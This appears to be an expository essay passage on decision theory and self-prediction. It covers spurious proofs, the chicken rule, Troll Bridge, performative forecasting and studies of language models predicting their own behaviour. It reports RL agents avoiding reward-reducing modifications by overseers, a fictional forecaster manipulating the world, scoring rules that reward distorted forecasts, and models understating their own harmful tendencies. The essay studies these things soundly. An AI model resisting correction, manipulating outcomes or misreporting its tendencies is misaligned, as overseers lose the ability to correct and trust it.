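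Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the more general case in which the action carried out may differ from the one the policy specified. They found that some common algorithms ignore these modifications, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid those that reduce their reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their model to show that the agent knows the state when it decides, but not whether anyone will override its decision.

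Langlois and Everitt mention damage that an agent does to itself as another kind of modification. Ignoring modifications is useful when a human operator makes them, because the agent has no reason to resist. But an agent that ignores all modifications also has no reason to avoid damaging itself in a way that makes it act badly later. It values its options as if it would still act well, like a possibilist professor who agrees to write a review but never will.

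## Programs that can prove what they will do

The cliff-walking robot learned the value of its moves by trying them. A program that has its own source code might instead deduce which action it will take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this creates for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models. Someone playing a video game can ask what each button would do without thinking about himself. An embedded agent's model of the world has to include the agent, so it might be able to deduce its own choice.

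A standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every truth of logic. If it knows its own code and the code involves no chance, it knows what it will do. The probability of an outcome given any other option is then zero divided by zero, as it was for the diner and the glass of petrol. Agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities have a stranger problem that can make them choose the worse of two options.

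### Five dollars or ten

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe the world as a short program that returns 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 10 if it takes the 10. The agent is also a program, and it has both its own code and the world's. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

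The agent takes the 5 if it searches for long enough, even though its design looks sensible. This is partly because "if" stands for the material conditional, as in Bonanno's models, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true whenever the agent takes the 5.

The rest of the explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By using numbers as codes, these systems can express statements about programs and about their own proofs. Löb's theorem is that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. With □X standing for "X is provable", this is:

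□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, though one might expect a reliable system to prove this for every P.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so it takes the 5.
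3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is true because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. So the agent finds a proof that favours the 5, and takes it.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The logic is valid and P is true. But the agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that the 10 would bring nothing, and that is true only because it rejects the 10. It can't learn otherwise from experience, since it never takes the 10.

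*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from someone else and acts on it only if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give the agent a proof that is spurious but still valid, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help.

### Why the agent doesn't prove the opposite

The same argument can't also show that the agent takes the 10, because a system that proved both actions would be inconsistent. The forum post *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022) claims that if an agent always obeys proofs about what it will do, Löb's theorem can show that it will take any action at all, but this can't be right for two actions at once. A program has to look for proofs in some order, and it can obey only one of two conflicting proofs.

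The code of Demski and Garrabrant's agent favours the 5. To prove that the agent takes the 5, the system only has to show that one proof favouring the 5 exists. To prove that the agent takes the 10, the system has to show that the search finds no such proof, which is much harder. In the comments on their forum post *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski explains that the argument would make the agent take the 10 if it looked first for proofs favouring the 10. He warns that the bias can be harder to see in other designs, since programmers don't usually expect the order of a search to affect which statements are true.

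Suppose the agent accepts any proof about the two payoffs and tries short proofs first. In the simple case it takes the 10, because the correct payoffs follow from the world's code in a few steps. But if a programmer replaces the world with a more complicated program that behaves identically, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious proof hardly changes in length, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

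Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when this happens for one class of agents. His agent tries the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. The argument requires the agent to know this order, because it must know both that a proof exists and that it will find that proof before any competing proof.

Such an agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the payoff it tries first for each. Suppose it starts with 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 yields 0. It would record this and take the 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the 10, so it takes the 5. If it instead starts with the highest possible payoff for both bills, it takes the 10.

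### The chicken rule

The best-known remedy is a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2011. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses it in an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent considers what would result if its whole algorithm gave one output or another. The agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that here reports whether a statement has a proof. It follows three steps:

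1. If there is a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that provably follows from taking it.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose there were a proof that taking the $10 bill yields 0. The world's code also gives a proof that taking it yields 10. Since it can't yield both, together they prove that the agent won't take the $10. By the chicken rule, the agent then takes it, so the system has proved something false. If the system proves only truths, there is no such spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10. Slepnev shows by the same reasoning that his agent takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's own program.

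The rebellious Bob defies every forecast he sees. This agent has a rule to do the same, but the rule prevents it from ever getting a forecast to defy.

Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. But he also proves that his agents need something like it. If all they know in advance is the list of actions and possible payoffs, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an action that the agent could prove it won't take would then look as good as possible.

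Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a similar agent, which looks for proofs of the best outcomes first. The agent avoids spurious proofs about itself but not about other programs. Suppose a program always chooses Low, where High yields 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and someone asks the agent for the program's best action. The program provably doesn't choose Medium, so "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3" is provable. If the agent considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

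Real programs don't have a halting oracle, and the chicken rule can fail without one. Garrabrant points out in the forum discussion that the rule was designed for a system that contains every consequence of what it proves. A limited search might miss "I take the 5" but find "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". Only the shorter sentence triggers the rule, so the agent could still use the longer one to reach the spurious conclusion.

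### A missing proof and a missing probability

The chicken rule resembles the weak thesis, since both keep every option open from the agent's point of view. If the agent can't prove that it won't take an option, taking it is consistent with everything the agent can prove. If we also treat what it can prove as what it fully believes, each option is a serious possibility in Levi's sense.

But the chicken rule only prevents the agent from proving what it will do, so the agent can still assign probabilities to its actions. An agent that has taken the larger bill in a million similar choices can have a credence of 0.999999 that it will do so again. It may even know that it will, just as the official knows from experience, without a proof, that she will refuse the bribe. The chicken rule is therefore compatible with kinds of self-knowledge that Ginet and Taylor thought impossible.

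Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis rules out credences of 0 and 1, so it is closer to a probabilistic version of the rule, under which the agent takes any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may ensure only that each action has an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The probabilistic rule still contradicts the strong thesis, because an agent needs probabilities for its own options to follow it.

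The two also have different rationales. Ginet thought that someone who knows her decision has nothing left to decide. The chicken rule exists because a proof that the agent won't take an option makes every claim about that option's payoff provable, so the agent can't compare its options properly. The choice can still be predicted under the rule, since the argument above proved that the agent takes the $10 bill, assuming that its system proves only truths. The agent can't make this argument within its own system because, as Kurt Gödel proved, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency.

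### Doubt and random exploration

Demski and Garrabrant think a little uncertainty about itself often doesn't solve the agent's problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can still make the spurious argument about the case where it does.

An agent's uncertainty about what it will do can make the comparison between its options well defined, but the comparison may still not be sensible. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and there would be many other bad consequences. It therefore expects the right-hand path to go badly and stays on the left. But if this is its only reason for going left, it is judging the right-hand path by the damage that would make it go right.

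A stronger remedy is exploration, in which the agent really does take each action with some small probability ε. In the forum discussion, a commenter called Gurkenglas describes an agent that chooses probabilities for the two bills, neither of which can be zero. Suppose it has proved that the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 0, and so takes the 10 only with probability ε. It then expects:

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 = 5 − 5ε

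But on average it gets:

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε

If ε is 0.01, the agent expects $4.95 but gets $5.05. The statement is therefore false, so proving it no longer makes it true. The spurious argument fails at the fourth step because the agent sometimes takes the $10.

Gurkenglas makes ε, the probability of exploring, infinitesimal so that the agent never loses anything by exploring. Garrabrant replies that the calculation requires justified uncertainty, which an agent that never explored would not have. An agent that explores with an ordinary probability will sometimes do things it can't undo, such as switching itself off.

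He also objects that the calculation assumes the payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of its parts. Suppose the agent wins if its coin matches a predictor's, and the predictor knows the agent's probability of showing heads but not the result. The predictor shows heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that always shows heads, or always tails, never wins, but one that shows each half the time wins half the time. Gurkenglas answers by treating each mixture as a separate action. This works if the agent has a private source of randomness that affects nothing else, but Garrabrant points out that such a source already separates the agent from its world, a separation that an embedded agent lacks.

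The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure what it will do should do something else. This is the chicken rule with a probability in place of a proof.

An agent may learn the wrong lesson even when exploration succeeds. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or treats it as an anomaly. The explorer might then learn that stealing is worthwhile, although an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job. As in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what kind of agent one is, and a random act is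 poor evidence about that.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that neither the chicken rule nor exploration solves. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through the stream for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, giving the agent −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

In the probabilistic version, the agent crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and wades if its probability of wading is 0. These two clauses are the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected value, and wades if there is a tie. It also gives probability 1 to anything it can prove. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as dumb. The agent can now reason as follows:

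1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. My expected value for crossing was then −10, which is worse than wading. So I can only have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, crossing leads to −10.

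So the agent wades. It would do so even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, and however unlikely it thought the chicken rule was to apply. It should weigh a small risk against a gain of 10, but it is certain that crossing would set off the explosion. If it valued crossing more highly and crossed for that reason, the troll would not blow up the bridge.

One reader replied that the agent's reasoning looks sane. This seems right if the agent acts only on proofs and the troll blows up the bridge when the agent's logic is inconsistent, because the agent can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent that uses probabilities can take risks, and it has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb. Demski compares it to a chess player who rejects a queen sacrifice that would force a win, because he thinks only bad players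 sacrifice their queens and a bad player would then fail to win. He also compares the agent to an evidential decision theorist who won't smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts crossing at random as dumb. Demski reports that an agent that explores and learns about logic over time may cross safely for years, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He omits the details of the argument, so it is less secure than the one above. An ordinary reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing.

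Another way to block the argument is to let the agent doubt what it proves. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski accepts that this can work but finds it unprincipled, because an agent's beliefs generally improve as they follow logic more closely, and here that improvement would make its decisions worse. He therefore wants a solution in which the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it has proved.

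### Comparing options without proofs about oneself

Troll Bridge is a problem for the chicken rule, but dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs. Demski suggests that the solution may be a full account of what would happen if an agent did something that it logically doesn't do. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles.

One proposal was to distinguish genuine conditionals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with a precursor to Troll Bridge, in which one action yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5.

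An agent could also ignore its own code and consider only how the world responds to each action, as in Pearl's interventions. That gives the right answer about the two bills. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, intervening on one program's action leaves the other's unchanged, so each program defects. Soares and Fallenstein think the programs should cooperate, but causal decision theorists would disagree.

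Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to intervene on the algorithm that both programs run, so that a change to one changes the other. They give two reasons why nobody yet knows how to do this in general. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm elsewhere, perhaps in another programming language. It would also have to know how changing one logical fact affects others, such as the behaviour of a program that copies the agent 80% of the time. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) adds that such an intervention still assumes that a function gives one output when it gives another. Functional decision theory depends on conditionals with assumptions like this, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that its proponents admit they lack a full account of them.

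People seem to manage without such a theory. A woman who knows that she will take the $10 bill can still see that taking the other would get her $5. If she thinks about herself, she may conclude that she would have to be blind to take the 5, but she still takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something that nobody has yet formalized. If so, a person can be certain of her choice and still compare her options, and spurious proofs give no general reason to accept the weak thesis. They show that self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that evaluates an option by adding "I take it" to everything it knows and seeing what follows.

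## Forecasts that make themselves true

The agent with the two bills took the $5 because it had proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and acting on the proof made its conclusion true. Forecasts about other people can work the same way. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so publishing it changes the probability of a run.

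Let q be the probability that the newspaper publishes, and f(q) the probability of a run once readers have reacted. The forecast is accurate if f(q) = q, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The number of accurate forecasts depends on how people react:

- Suppose readers react gradually, so that f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0.9 makes the probability 0.82, and a forecast of 0.2 makes it 0.26. Only 0.5 is accurate.
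- Suppose readers stay calm if the forecast is below 0.5 and panic otherwise. The probability of a run is 0.05 if they stay calm and 0.95 if they panic, so 0.05 and 0.95 are both accurate.
- Suppose the central bank always prevents a run if the forecast is at least 0.5, but a run is certain if the forecast is lower. No forecast is accurate, just as no forecast shown to the rebellious Bob could be.

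The third case is extreme, but weaker versions are common. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an epidemic forecast can lead to public health measures that make the forecast look wrong.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, who was writing about election polls, showed that an accurate public forecast always exists if people react to forecasts continuously. This means that their reaction has no sudden jumps. For a single yes-or-no event, f(q) is the event's probability when the public forecast is q. The difference f(q) − q can't be negative when q is 0 or positive when q is 1, so if it changes continuously it must be zero somewhere, and the forecast is accurate there. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to any finite number of outcomes. No forecast is accurate for Bob because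 he jumps from certainly pressing the button to certainly not pressing it. If he pressed it with probability 1 − q instead, a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

Continuity doesn't guarantee that there is only one accurate forecast. There is only one if, when the forecast changes, the probability always changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that amount, as in the gradual case. When readers may panic, the newspaper can know everything about them and still have no evidence that favours 0.05 over 0.95, because whichever one it publishes will be correct. It could choose 0.05 to protect the bank's customers, but not on grounds of accuracy.

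### Paying a forecaster to be accurate

A scoring rule rewards forecasters according to what happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. One proper rule penalizes her by the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

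Without the assumption, the rule can punish accuracy. These are the expected losses when readers react gradually:

| **Forecast** | **Resulting probability of a run** | **Expected loss** |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| **0.25** | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **0.75** | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| **1** | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast gets the worst expected score. The expected loss is f(1 − f) + (f − q)², where q is the forecast and f is the resulting probability of the event. The second term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The first measures how uncertain the event is, which a forecaster normally can't change. Here she can, because forecasting 0 or 1 makes the event more predictable, and this lowers her expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

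Even a small influence can distort the forecast. If f(q) = 0.24 + 0.2q, the accurate forecast is 0.3, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.23, which makes the true probability about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the reaction varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at one of the extremes. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

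In their version of the bank, the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 0.1, which makes a run unlikely. The newspaper could score even better by forecasting a run with certainty, which by their formula makes a run 94.6% likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a machine with this kind of incentive. Its makers want only accurate predictions, but it interferes with the world in ways they didn't intend. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them, which makes them rise. The story also describes the opposite incentive, which arises when forecasters compete. Someone who can cause an unlikely event can profit by betting on it first, so a market in forecasts may reward people for making the world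 less predictable.

A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's effect on such an event has a known limit, some proper rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But any such rule penalizes errors near some probabilities vastly more than errors of the same size near others. No proper rule can guarantee this accuracy when there are three or more outcomes.

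### Forecasts that have nothing left to correct

Another solution is to change how the forecaster learns. Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.9, finds that runs happen 82% of the time, and publishes 0.82 next. Its next two forecasts are 0.756 and about 0.70, and later ones approach 0.5. At each step it treats the probability of a run as given and tries only to match it.

Perdomo and colleagues gave this subject its name in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which covers any predictive model whose use changes the data it predicts. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data the first model produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted. For the bank with gradual readers, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes the difference as one between hindsight and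 a counterfactual. If the newspaper publishes 0.5 and runs happen half the time, no other forecast would have been better for those events, but publishing 0 would have changed the events.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability for AI forecasters because a stable forecast is always accurate, and the system doesn't select it for its effects. When there are several stable forecasts, the one the system reaches depends on incidental factors such as its starting point. In the example of the panicking readers, a first forecast of 0.4 leads to a stable forecast of 0.05, and a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.95. The customers may still lose their savings, but the system doesn't choose its forecast to bring that about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) addresses the 1954 question for forecasters that learn from data. It shows how to find forecasters that influence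 events and still make predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes, and it examines how valuable such predictions are.

### Choosing a forecast of oneself

An agent's forecast of its own act can influence the act more directly than a newspaper influences its readers. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that an agent that models itself well enough has, in effect, decided. In its example, someone who thinks she is competent works at improving and becomes more competent, while someone who thinks she isn't gives up and gets worse, so either belief would be true. The post concludes that the agent's real decision is to choose the most effective of its accurate self-forecasts.

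Suppose the woman thinking of running a marathon will train if and only if her credence that she will run is at least 0.5. She has a 95% chance of running if she trains and a 5% chance if she doesn't. She is like the newspaper with the panicking readers, and if she prefers to run, she should adopt a credence of 0.95. This looks like a decision to run, since she adopts the credence because she wants to run, and adopting it makes her likely to. But if she had started at 0.6 and corrected her forecast to 0.95, her credence would be just as accurate without her having chosen anything. So an accurate self-forecast isn't enough for a decision, and it also matters whether she reached it because of her reasons for running.

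Not every decision is a choice among accurate forecasts. If her chance of running were 0.1 + 0.8q, her only accurate credence would be 0.5. Being certain that she would run would make her more likely to do so, but the certainty would be unjustified. Bob can decide to press the button even though he could never show himself an accurate forecast of it. Tereza's credence of 0.4375 in going to Aleppo was also a resting point, but it didn't settle which city she would be in.

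The post also claims that people who can predict themselves well enough shouldn't suffer from weakness of will, which its author describes in the comments as a failure to predict oneself. One reader objected that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. Another compared a person to two agents sharing a skull, one that makes plans and one that likes lying in bed, and pointed out that the second can still win even if both are predicted accurately. These objections seem right. If the runner has a 5% chance of running no matter what she believes, 5% is her only accurate forecast, and choosing another won't improve her chances.

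A defender of the strong thesis can accept all of this. To compare the two forecasts, the runner needs only the probability of running *given* each one, not a credence that she will run. She does end up with the figure 0.95, but because she adopted it for its effects, Levi could call it the strength of an intention. Joyce would call it a belief that makes itself true.

### Whether language models know their own behaviour best

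Researchers can use language models to test whether a system can forecast its own behaviour better than an outsider can. The answer depends on what the system is asked to forecast. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing first.

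The models did poorly at first, so the researchers finetuned them, or trained them further on selected examples. They trained one model on facts about its own answers and a different model on the same kind of facts about the first model's answers, then tested both on new tasks. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's answers didn't close the gap.

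The advantage disappeared on other questions. The models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. When asked whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a feature of its answer by internally working out what the answer would be and then reading off that feature. This would explain why it fails with long answers, which it can't work out in one step. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this kind of simulation gives a model access that outsiders lack, but deny that it shows that the model monitors its own states. Simulation is a little like transparency, since the model answers a question about itself by considering the question whose answer it is predicting.

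A simpler explanation is that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore compares a model with another that has nearly identical knowledge. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements about sentences tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models do predict themselves better, because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

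Results from 2026 on models without special training are mixed. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own answer and predicting their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which is suggestive but not strong evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations instead of forecasts. A model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

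Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem, and both predicted that adding a misleading statement to it would make no difference. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Training improved such predictions, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. In another pair, each model had an advantage in predicting itself on one task.

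The most thorough negative result concerns general tendencies rather than single answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, for example how often they abandoned a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected. They then compared several ways of forecasting those rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 that they were unrelated:

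| **Basis of the forecast** | **Average correlation** |
|---|---|
| **The model's forecast of itself, from a description of the situation** | 0.04 |
| **The model's forecast of itself, from the exact test questions** | 0.24 |
| **The model's forecast of "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions** | 0.28 |
| **Other models' forecasts of themselves, from the same questions** | 0.35 |
| **Other models' measured behaviour** | 0.53 |

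Asking a model about itself gave no better forecasts than asking it about AI agents in general, and larger models showed no clear improvement. Models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. In some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. But their forecasts of themselves were also poor in evaluations where they differed a great deal, such as those testing whether they followed a company's policies.

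Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's kind of training. One Llama model's accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training a model directly on its measured tendencies helped more, but it raised the same difficulty as the newspaper's forecasts: the training changed the model's behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe what it had been like before. To be accurate, it would have to reach a fixed point, where its behaviour after training matches the behaviour it was trained to forecast. Gemma came close after one round because its behaviour hardly changed, while Llama's changed about five times as much. Zeng and colleagues found that updating the training examples as the model changed made no significant difference, so the problem may be small when the training is light.

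Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model can report a single answer because the computation that produces the answer already contains it, whereas no single computation contains a tendency across many situations. If so, a model needs a record of its past behaviour to predict its tendencies, as an outsider does. When they gave models their own records, the models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when a different model made the forecasts from the same records.
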